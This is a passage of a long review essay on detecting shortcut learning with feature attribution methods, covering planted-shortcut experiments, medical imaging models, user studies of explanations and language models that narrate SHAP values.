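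Newer networks still do worse on outside data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that when models trained on CheXpert were tested on other collections, AUPRC, a measure that depends on the share of alarms that are correct, fell by up to 0.411, while AUROC fell less. Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, because labelling practices differ between collections and AUPRC falls automatically where a disease is rarer.

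### Models trained without labels

Many developers now start with a large model trained on images without diagnostic labels, and fit a small classifier to its output. Any shortcut in the large model can affect every classifier built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) look for such shortcuts with BiLRP, a version of LRP that explains why a model represents two images as similar. BiLRP scores pairs of regions, one from each image.

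They first built a covid-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a pretrained medical model, using X-rays from the NIH and a second source to imitate conditions early in the pandemic. Its accuracy was 88.6% with both classes weighted equally. It classified every NIH image correctly but wrongly flagged 40% of the covid-free images from the second source. BiLRP traced the similarity between pairs of covid-positive images to text that appeared in both. Anyone who knew the sources could have found the gap in error rates without attribution, and DeGrave and colleagues had already given reason to suspect text. BiLRP identified a probable cause without using the sources or the diagnoses.

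General-purpose models had similar problems. CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions, treated pictures of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. When the researchers added the logo to every picture in a truck-classification test, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching altered versions of the same picture, responded to the people in photographs of fish and very little to the fish. On pictures with people in them, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins' from 83.1% to 75.6%. Those pictures may be harder for other reasons, so this test is less conclusive than the first, although an ordinary supervised network's accuracy was generally more stable.

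Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. Text in an image often helps to match it with its caption, and a person in the centre of a photograph usually remains visible after cropping.

Their factory-inspection example shows more clearly how attribution can raise the suspicion. A simple detector flagged a product as defective when its picture differed enough from pictures of sound products. In the heat maps, most of the relevance was on the defects, but some was on the background. To find out which property of the background mattered, the researchers divided the relevance by spatial frequency, from gradual shading to fine detail. Most of the relevance that the defects didn't explain came from fine detail.

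The share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26% after a switch to a better method of resizing the pictures, which smooths out fine detail. This happened even though image quality had improved. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported that every detector it studied relied on the wrong features in at least some cases.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that, in newer models that handle both images and text, good average accuracy can hide very low accuracy on particular diagnoses, just as the average for pneumothorax hid the failures on patients without drains. But a model may fail on a diagnosis because it never learned to recognise it, so the paper's result alone does not indicate a shortcut.

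### Wrong findings with plausible heat maps

If heat maps usually highlighted areas away from the anatomy when a model relied on a shortcut, a doctor could use them to decide whether to trust a finding at a new hospital. Chapagai and colleagues tested a version of this idea with a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer type of network. They trained both on NIH X-rays and tested them on X-rays from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the positive findings were false.

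For each finding, they divided the share of the heat map that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. A value of 1 means no concentration on the chest. The convolutional network's median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for true and false findings alike. They then measured how well this value separated true findings from false ones, compared with the network's own confidence:

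| Test site | AUROC, heat map | AUROC, confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The heat map was useful only in Hanoi, and even there, adding it to a confidence-based check calibrated at the NIH made the check worse. After accounting for confidence, more concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer errors in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues think much of this change came from a different mix of findings. For the transformer, adding the heat map made almost no difference anywhere.

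The study examined errors in general, and no radiologists judged the maps. It also used only one summary of each map, which would detect a network's reliance on a metal token in the corner but not on a chest drain, because the drain lies inside the chest.

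## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Chapagai and colleagues could not check whether their heat maps were correct, because nobody knew which parts of each X-ray the networks had used. Experimenters can avoid this problem with a *planted shortcut*, a misleading signal they add to the training data so that they know what the model relies on. For example, they might paste a hospital tag onto the training images of one class. After training, they add the tag to new images to confirm that it changes the model's predictions. Then they compute attributions and measure how clearly these point to the tag.

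Without such a test, people tend to judge attributions by how sensible they look. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of SmoothGrad, which its inventors presented as an improvement because its maps were less noisy, although nobody knows whether an accurate map should be smooth. A map that matches a doctor's reasoning could also be wrong, if the model reached the same diagnosis from a watermark.

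### A tag on hand X-rays

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether attributions would show an engineer who receives a finished model that it relies on a hospital tag, if the engineer did not already know.

The main example was a model trained on 12,282 images to sort hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, from infancy to post-puberty. Other experiments used knee X-rays graded for arthritis and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each case, the researchers planted a signal in one class: a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag marked the pre-puberty class.

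To confirm that a model used the signal, they calculated a *spurious score*. They took images that did not have the signal and that the model did not assign to the marked class $j$. The score is the share of these that the model moves into class $j$ when someone adds the signal:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl[f(x + \text{signal}) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\bigr].$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class that the model predicts for image $x$. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for a signal, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. They left out models in between, so the experiments provide little evidence about models that rely only partly on a signal.

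The score also depends on the model's classification threshold. Suppose the invented sand model issues a warning whenever its forecast exceeds 10%. Recording sand on an unsanded runway raises the forecast from 2.8% to 34%, which always triggers a warning, so the score is 1. With a threshold of 50%, the model would never issue a warning and the score would be 0, even though sand is its only input.

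### What the maps showed

Adebayo and colleagues tested four attribution methods, but not SHAP. The simplest was the plain gradient map. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network.

The researchers compared maps using the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two pictures look and equals 1 for identical pictures. As a rough guide, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The "ideal map" in the results below highlights the tag and nothing else. These are the averages for the hand X-rays:

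| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged images: spurious model and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Untagged images: spurious model and normal model | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tagged images: normal model and spurious model | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tagged images: normal model and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

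The first row, which the paper calls the known-signal measure, is moderately encouraging. An analyst who already suspects that the model relies on the tag can choose tagged images, make a map for the pre-puberty class and usually see the tag highlighted. This did not work for the blurred background, where the measure was between 0.13 and 0.21.

The second row, the cause-for-concern measure, represents the engineer who does not know about the tag and looks at ordinary X-rays. If a spurious model's maps resemble a normal model's, the engineer gets no warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods failed here, but their figures support this clearly only for guided backpropagation. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by the paper's own guide, so the maps from the two kinds of model did differ. This difference is hard to interpret because the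 paper does not report how much the maps of two normal models differ.

I think the practical conclusion still holds, for a simpler reason. The engineer has only one model, and without a normal model for comparison, wouldn't notice that the map of an untagged hand is slightly unusual. The map also can't highlight the tag, because the tag isn't in the picture.

The attribution methods also produced false alarms. The maps of normal models resembled the ideal map for a tag-reliant model too, with scores from 0.46 to 0.61 (last row). In the dog photographs, the plain gradient maps of normal models were closer to the ideal map (0.76) than those of spurious models (0.71). An analyst who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a model depended on it when it did not.

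Guided backpropagation was the best method at finding a known tag and the worst for false alarms. A likely explanation from earlier research is that methods of this type produce much the same map whatever the later layers of the network have learned, so they would highlight a sharp-edged tag in any model.

Some of the false alarms may be less serious than they look. A model classed as "normal" can still respond to the tag, as long as the response rarely changes the predicted class. The ideal map is also blank outside the tag, so a mostly blank map may score fairly well whatever it highlights. But these points only cast doubt on the size of the problem, and participants in the paper's user study did not reliably reject the spurious models either.

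### Forcing the model to use the signal

A planted signal shows which features a correct attribution should highlight only if the model can't predict well without that signal. Zhou and colleagues found that some earlier experiments did not meet this condition. In one, led by Adebayo, every picture of a dog or bird had a background that matched its label, and the correct attribution was supposed to fall entirely on the background. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data, it was accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both, so it was unclear which of them a good attribution map should highlight.

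They raise a similar objection to the benchmark in Yang (2019), *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. Yang trained pairs of models for which a given feature should matter more to one model than to the other, and found that some methods were more prone than others to highlight unimportant features. But if the background perfectly predicts the label, a model could ignore an object that also predicts it, and a method that gives the object no credit would be right.

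The objection also applies in part to the hand X-rays. A high spurious score proves that adding the tag is enough to change a prediction, but the model may still use the bones when the tag is there. A map that highlights both might therefore be more accurate than the "ideal" one.

Zhou and colleagues' solution is to make the original labels useless. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, and then add the signal according to the new label. For a task with two classes, a model that ignores the signal has an expected accuracy of at most

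$$p^* = \max(r,\ 1-r).$$

With $r = 0.5$, the labels are random, so a model cannot exceed 50% accuracy without using the signal. A model with 95% accuracy must therefore be using it.

The researchers applied this to photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse, with 1,000 training images per species. The planted signals were a watermark, blurring, added noise, and changes in brightness or hue. Of 100 models, 70 reached accuracy above 95%. For these, the researchers calculated the share of total attribution, ignoring signs, that fell within the altered part of the image. This share should have been close to 100%.

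None of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its scores in the altered region when that region covered 40% of the image. Random scores would place 40% there, so SHAP was only about halfway between chance and a perfect result.

The altered region has to include every place where a signal could have appeared. Suppose a watermark appears at the top of images in one class and at the bottom in the other. A model can recognise the second class from the empty space at the top, and an attribution map that highlights that space is then correct. Some earlier tests would have counted this highlighting as an error.

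### Planted words

In text, a shortcut can be a particular word, which makes it easier to say what an attribution method should highlight. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted made-up words in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The simplest shortcut was a single word that indicated the label. In a harder version, the word indicated the label only if a second special word was also present. In another, two words appeared in every planted example and their order determined the label.

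Planted shortcuts imitate real ones. When a film review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", classifiers trained on such reviews base their predictions mostly on the rating, though the "3" alone would not indicate a bad review.

The researchers enlarged each dataset by 20% with planted examples. To stop the models from treating the special words as a sign of an artificial example, they also scattered single words from the harder shortcuts among ordinary texts, where those words had no meaning. On a test set in which only the planted words predicted the label, models trained on the planted data were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained on the original data were 50% accurate, which confirmed that nothing else in the texts was useful.

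Each method was scored on how many of the planted words it put at the top of its ranking, and on how far down the ranking the last planted word appeared. If a method ranks the two words of an ordered pair first and fourth, it scores one half on the first measure and four on the second.

The results depended heavily on details that users rarely think about, such as whether the method explains the model's probability or the raw score behind it, how it combines the numbers that represent each word, and what it treats as an empty input. Some of the most popular settings did badly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well on BERT, a widely used language model. For the same prediction on one review, different methods gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, the lowest score and a middling one.

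Bastings and colleagues recommend planting the kind of shortcut one is worried about and choosing the attribution method that finds it. This is sensible, but it requires guessing what the shortcut might be. They limited their study to shortcuts made of words, because a person would struggle to infer a grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words.

### A classifier that reads the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) give a more favourable answer to Adebayo and colleagues' question in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They first use a toy example to show a weakness in the similarity measures. They compared perfect heat maps, which put all the weight on a planted stripe when the model used it, with maps of pure noise. On the known-signal measure, the perfect maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965.

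Their own measure replaces the human analyst with a second classifier. They trained 100 models that relied on a planted signal and 100 that did not. They then trained the second classifier to tell the two kinds apart, using attribution maps from 70 models of each kind. The score is this classifier's accuracy on maps from the remaining 60 models. A score of 50% means the maps did not help it distinguish the two kinds.

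The researchers used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes and planted a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image. For integrated gradients, the classifier's accuracy was:

| Planted signal | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, unmarked images of other classes | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, unmarked images of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
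| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The surprising results are in the columns for unmarked images. These images neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class it marked, and the maps showed nothing a person would notice. The classifier could still identify the models that relied on the signal, in one collection almost perfectly. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that attributions contain a lot of information about shortcuts that people cannot see.

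That conflicts less with the findings on hand X-rays than it seems to. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether the maps look different, while Cardozo and colleagues asked whether they differ in any systematic way. The second classifier also had a big advantage over the engineer because it was trained on 70 models that relied on the signal it had to detect, and someone who can train those models already knows the shortcut. The two groups of models also had different training data, and the classifier may have picked up some other trace of that difference. To help the engineer, a classifier trained on squares and stripes would have to recognise reliance on a signal absent from its training examples, which the study did not test.

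### Comparing a model with one that predicts the attribute

Achara and colleagues developed OSCAR, a newer method that compares heat maps from three models, and tested it on something closer to a real shortcut than an added mark. They selected the training images so that a natural attribute predicted the label. In their 10,000 chest X-rays, 99.5% of the women had fluid around the lungs and 99.5% of the men did not. They did the same with hair colour and gender in photographs of faces, and made a similar but smaller selection of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease and sex.

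The models learned the shortcut. On a test set with equal numbers in each group, one of the chest X-ray models was right only 26% of the time in the group where it was least accurate.

To compare the three models, OSCAR takes each region's median rank over all the test images. It then uses the balanced model's ranking to predict the other two and keeps the errors, $e_{\text{test}}$ for the model under test and $e_{\text{sex}}$ for the model that predicts sex. The result is the correlation between them:

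$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}(e_{\text{test}},\ e_{\text{sex}}).$$

A high correlation is a sign of the shortcut. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across the three datasets, and they fell as the researchers added counterexamples, such as men with fluid around the lungs. When counterexamples made up 40% of the training images, the correlation was near zero for chest X-rays and negative for faces. This drop is the best evidence for the method, because it shows that the measure responds to the shortcut's strength.

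Researchers sometimes use a simpler test, checking whether another classifier can recover a patient's sex from a network's internal values. That test would have been misleading here, because a network can carry information about sex without basing its diagnosis on it. For one type of network, the classifier recovered sex about as well from the balanced chest X-ray model (an AUROC of 0.91) as from the biased one (0.92).

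OSCAR needs labels for the suspected attribute, and anyone who has those labels can compare the model's accuracy between groups without making heat maps, as the 26% figure shows. OSCAR adds the location of the shortcut. This was informative for faces, where it pointed to the lower part of the face and not the hair. In the chest X-rays, the evidence was spread over much of the image, which is less useful to an engineer.

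Achara and colleagues tested their follow-up method, which sorts images into groups, by again creating strong correlations in the training data, this time in five collections that included bird photographs, tissue samples and skin lesions. They used eight groups for each collection. Of the ten most typical images in one group of faces, nine showed men, eight showed blond hair, and the model got nine wrong. This group is not typical, because the researchers displayed the groups with the most errors.

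A fairer test used half the images to estimate how error-prone each group was, then ranked the other half by risk. In all five collections, the riskiest 20% of images contained well over 20% of the errors. An auditor could use this ranking to decide which images to inspect first, though estimating the risk requires correct labels for the first half.

If the model relied on the regions that the method identified as the source of the shortcut, hiding them should have reduced the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups. Hiding them narrowed the gap for chest X-rays but widened it for birds and tissue samples. The test is not conclusive, because hiding regions also creates images unlike any in the training data. Even so, the mixed results mean that when one of these maps highlights a region, that is weak evidence that the model depends on it.

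### Models that read both images and text

Some models make a prediction from an image and a text together, such as an X-ray and a radiologist's notes. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for shortcuts in such models by checking whether a prediction depends on the image or the text more than is usual for that model.

Their method, counterfactual modality attribution, first searches for a slightly edited image and text that together change the prediction. It then runs the model on each combination of original and edited versions. Let $v$ be the log-odds of the original prediction, with the originals in use given in brackets. The contributions of the image, the text and their interaction are

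$$\Phi_I = v(I) - v(\varnothing), \qquad \Phi_T = v(T) - v(\varnothing),$$

$$\Phi_{IT} = v(I,T) - v(I) - v(T) + v(\varnothing).$$

The method compares these three numbers with those for a reference group of ordinary cases, and flags a prediction if its numbers are unusual.

The researchers planted shortcuts in two datasets. In the first, which paired handwritten digits with short text records, a small mark in the corner of the image indicated the digit 0 in 2% of cases, and a line of text naming a site indicated the digit in another 2%. In the second, which contained chest X-rays with reports, a hospital marker in the image indicated an abnormal result in 6% of cases. They then tested cases in which the model had followed the shortcut against the other evidence.

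At a stricter setting, the method flagged every image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. At a looser setting, it caught 81.0% of the text shortcuts but wrongly flagged 4.4% of the ordinary digit cases and 6.7% of the ordinary X-ray cases. These percentages come from very few cases. There were only 15 ordinary digit cases and 10 ordinary X-ray cases, each run three times, so each false-positive rate reflects two false alarms. The text shortcuts were all in the digit data, so the 81.0% doesn't measure how well the method works on medical reports.

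InterSHAP, an older method that separates the contributions of image and text, detected shortcuts about as well as the new method, with an AUROC of 0.985 for digits compared with 0.987. The new method's main advantage is that its edits show where the shortcut is. Removing the corner mark changed one prediction from 0 back to 7, the digit in the picture. The edited region matched the planted mark almost exactly, whereas KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating SHAP values, located the mark poorly.

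Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts may go undetected because they are part of the model's usual behaviour. In their tests, a case looked unusual if it was far from its 25th-nearest neighbour in the reference group, which contained only four examples of each shortcut. At the invented airport, crews sand 13.5% of runways, so a reference group of 200 landings would contain about 27 with sand. A sanded landing would therefore have enough sanded neighbours to look normal. The method is suited to shortcuts that are rarer than sanding.

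### Features inside a language model

Researchers apply attribution to features inside a language model as well as to inputs such as pixels, words or table columns. They find these features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to express the model's internal values as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as praise or a type of punctuation, so its score is easier to interpret than a score for a single internal value.

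Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP on 32,768 such features from GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution.

One experiment created a test with a known answer by adding a clause expressing an opinion to neutral sentences, or by deleting the only opinion word from other sentences. The AUROC for identifying the features changed by the edit from high SHAP scores was 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions. The language model itself had responded to the deletions, since its preference between the words "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of pairs.

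Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word changes many features slightly, so no single feature stands out. Similarly, attributions for untagged X-rays revealed little about a signal that was missing from the input. But the edits to the film reviews involved ordinary opinion words, which the model is supposed to use, rather than planted shortcuts, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether SHAP would find a shortcut among these features.

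The study also found that attribution methods can agree with one another yet poorly predict how features affect a model. This matters because analysts often trust a result more when several methods agree on it. SHAP and two gradient methods agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. The researchers then changed features directly and measured the effect on the language model. The methods' scores had correlations of at most 0.28 with the size of that effect and did not reliably predict its direction. For the simplest classifier, the three methods give identical scores as a matter of algebra, so their agreement is not evidence that the scores are right.

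Models that write text pose a further problem, because each word they produce becomes an input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured attributions for a model's answers to 120 questions. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. Someone looking for a shortcut in the question could wrongly conclude that the question hardly mattered. The scores measure only what helped to predict the next word, given the words already written. To study the question's influence on the answer, an analyst has to hold the model's earlier words fixed and divide the attribution among the question's words only.

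### How closely a tag resembles sand

In one respect, a planted tag is easier to find than sand on a runway, because the experimenters add it independently of everything else in the image. Nothing about a hand predicts the letters "MGH" except the class they mark. Sanding, however, is correlated with low temperatures, snowfall and the type of contamination, all of which a model of slipperiness should use. At Oslo, the weather data could replace almost everything in the runway reports. The model can then rely on many inputs at once, and a map that highlights only one of them would be wrong.

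Zhou and colleagues' coin-flip labels give the most certain answers but are the least like the sanding example, because they remove every legitimate reason for a prediction. The experiments with sex and hair colour are closer to it. Sex affects many parts of an X-ray, including some where a doctor would look for disease. But the researchers made the attribute agree with the label in 99.5% of cases, while only two-thirds of the sanded runways at the invented airport have ice.

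Sand is also easier to find because it has a named column. An engineer looking at untagged X-rays cannot see the tag, but a summary plot can show the sand column for every landing, sanded or not. The poor results for blurred backgrounds and untagged images are therefore only weak evidence against using SHAP on tabular data. With tables, the bigger danger is that an analyst sees the variable's score and finds it plausible, as with advertising in Dillon and colleagues' simulation. The findings on false alarms apply more directly to tables, because conditional SHAP can credit sand in a model that ignores it.

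The most important difference is that experimenters know a tag cannot affect the age of anyone's bones, because they pasted it on, so a model that uses it is making a mistake. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about sand. At the two airports with identical records, sand was a surrogate at the first and a real cause of slippery landings at the second, but with a warning threshold of 10%, its spurious score would be 1 at both. Planting a tag tests whether an attribution can find what a model relies on, which is the easier half of the problem.

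The simulations by Dillon and colleagues and by Carriero and colleagues come closer to planting a surrogate, because the researchers withheld a cause and knew what the remaining inputs stood for. But these simulations had only a handful of inputs. A better test for the airport would start from real weather records that include ice. Experimenters would generate a sanding column from the ice record by a known rule, remove the ice record and train the model on the rest. They could then vary how much the weather reveals about the ice, and find the point at which the sanding column no longer stands out in the attributions.

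## Whether people notice the shortcut

Even if the sanding column stands out in the attributions, someone has to look at the plot and realise the score is odd. Researchers study this by showing people a faulty model, with or without explanations, and asking whether they would trust it.

### Huskies in the snow

The best-known test comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced an attribution method called LIME. To explain the classification of an image, LIME divides the picture into patches, greys out random sets of them and records the model's output $f(z)$ for each altered picture $z$. It then fits a simple additive model $g$ to those outputs by minimising

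$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - g(z)\bigr]^2,$$

where the weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for pictures closer to the original. The coefficient of each patch in $g$ is its score.

The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, choosing them so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw the same pictures with LIME explanations, and answered again:

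| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned the snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large effect, but the conditions were close to ideal. All the students had taken a graduate course in machine learning, snow is easy to see, and both mistakes pointed to it. Nearly half the students had suspected the snow before seeing any explanation. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so some of the change may have come from having another chance to think. The students never judged a sound classifier, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations would have made them distrust that too.

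Ribeiro and colleagues ran a second experiment with a shortcut they had not planted. A classifier separated online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94.0% accuracy, partly by using words from the message headers. "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were about atheism. A version trained without many of these words scored lower on held-out posts, at 88.6%, but higher on websites about the two subjects, at 69.0% compared with 57.3% for the original.

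Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning compared the two classifiers' explanations for a handful of posts. They were good at picking the one that would work better on other data, even though the other classifier had higher held-out accuracy. They did better when an algorithm selected posts that together covered the most influential words than when the posts were random. Ribeiro and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which people examined many of a classifier's mistakes on the same collection, without explanations, and missed the problem.

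### Warned and unwarned participants

After measuring heat maps, Adebayo and colleagues studied 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals.

Some participants saw only the model's predictions, and others also saw one of three types of explanation. SmoothGrad produced heat maps. Influence functions listed the training images that had most affected a prediction. TCAV measured how strongly a class depended on a chosen concept, such as a tag. To use TCAV, an analyst collects images that contain the concept, finds the direction in the network's internal values that distinguishes them from other images, and calculates how the class score changes as those values move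 in that direction.

The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound model, unwarned | Sound model, warned | Spurious model, unwarned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

No explanation led unwarned participants to reject the spurious model, and among the warned participants only those using TCAV did so.

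Unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated the spurious model one point below the sound one, while those without explanations rated both models the same. The explanations apparently raised some doubt, but too little to stop a deployment.

TCAV's apparent success with warned participants is also uncertain. Their median for the spurious model was one point below their median for the sound model, the same gap as in the unwarned group. The warning may have made them more cautious about both models without helping them tell the two apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. TCAV also has a built-in advantage, because someone has to name a concept before the method can test it.

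### The people aged 38

A table with named columns should make a shortcut easier to notice. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used 1994 American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Five of them used SHAP plots, and six used the curves of an additive model like the one for pneumonia.

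The researchers built six common problems into the task. For 10% of the people with high incomes, they replaced the recorded age with 38, the average in the data. Analysts often fill in missing values this way, and here it made the model's predictions jump at age 38. The researchers asked directly how age related to income, and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing the problem. Only four of the 11 participants noticed it. Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

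One participant saw the jump and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared average ages in the data and was satisfied when the result agreed with SHAP. But the data contained the same altered ages that the model used, so the agreement was no evidence that the ages were right.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw the real plots, while others saw versions with the input names rearranged so that the least influential inputs appeared the most influential. The rearranged plots made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but did not significantly change how ready they thought it was for deployment or how many of them expressed suspicion. Across all versions, about two-thirds of participants rated the model favourably for deployment.

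Few participants understood what the plots measured. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis in an explanation of a single prediction, and 1.9% could do so for a plot of one input across many people. People read the additive model's curves more accurately than the SHAP plots, but the models differed as well as the charts. Participants with more experience of machine learning read the plots more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings. They were also less confident in the explanations and the model, but these correlations were weak (−0.17 and −0.27). The paper calls the first one strong.

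### A story for any plot

Several people in the survey explained the model's behaviour instead of questioning it. One saw that being widowed raised the forecast and reasoned that widowed people are more likely to inherit assets. Another, who had been given rearranged plots, described a married, white, college-educated person in full-time work and concluded that a high income "makes actual sense". These explanations draw on what people already believe about incomes, so they can sound convincing even when the plot is wrong.

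Plots that contain only correct information can encourage the same habit. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested 83 people with a model that predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. The model was right 93.7% of the time, less often than if it had predicted that everyone would pass (94.8%).

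All participants saw each candidate's profile and the model's prediction. One group also saw accuracy figures, and another saw those figures, charts of the candidate's grades and other characteristics, and profiles of similar candidates. The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also followed it in 89.3% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 75.3% in the other groups. Participants with the least information were the most likely to report possible race or gender bias, but only 12 of 28 did. No participant fully identified what drove the predictions.

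Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature attributions, which would have revealed the model's use of race and gender, so their experiment does not show that attributions fail. But it suggests that other charts shown alongside an attribution can distract people from it, especially charts of inputs the model ignores.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Clinicians know far more about chest X-rays than most of these participants knew about the data they saw. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Without a model, 73.0% of their diagnoses were correct.

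Each clinician then received predictions from standard models for three patients and from deliberately biased models for three others. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps. The changes in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
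|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heat maps recovered about two points of the lost accuracy (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial therefore cannot rule out a useful benefit, but even at the top of that interval, clinicians would be about four points less accurate than with no model at all.

In the published example, the heat map for the age-based model highlighted bones outside the lungs. A clinician would know that pneumonia is in the lungs, but would still have to realise that the model was using bone density as a sign of age. Jabbour comments that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, so they had little chance to spot a pattern.

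Heat maps may add little even when nobody has made the model biased. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, but that further increase was not statistically significant.

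### When a language model reads the scores

Some developers now use language models to turn SHAP values into prose. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such prose helps a reader, using the language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in place of human readers. The study collected 2,730 judgments about a model that forecast a French household's weekly electricity use.

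In one task, the readers estimated the size of the forecast's error by choosing one of four ranges. They were right 41.7% of the time when they had the inputs, the SHAP values and the model's accuracy figures, and 39.2% when they also had a written explanation, a difference that could easily be chance. None of the five tasks showed an improvement in accuracy from adding the written explanation.

The task closest to finding a shortcut involved unusual inputs that made the forecast unreliable. The prose appeared to make readers less likely to flag a problem. Lukassen and colleagues call this rationalisation, because the prose gave a reason for the strange values. The readers were two language models, both old by 2026 standards, so the experiment is weak evidence about current models or human readers.

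A language model that explains the attributions in words can also introduce errors. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, asked five language models to explain decisions such as loan refusals from SHAP values, and found that they sometimes made plausible but false statements. Such errors are a particular danger when looking for surrogates. If a language model wrongly described sand as lowering the forecast because sand ought to lower it, the engineer would miss the clue. A more faithful language model removed the differences in such errors between social groups, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

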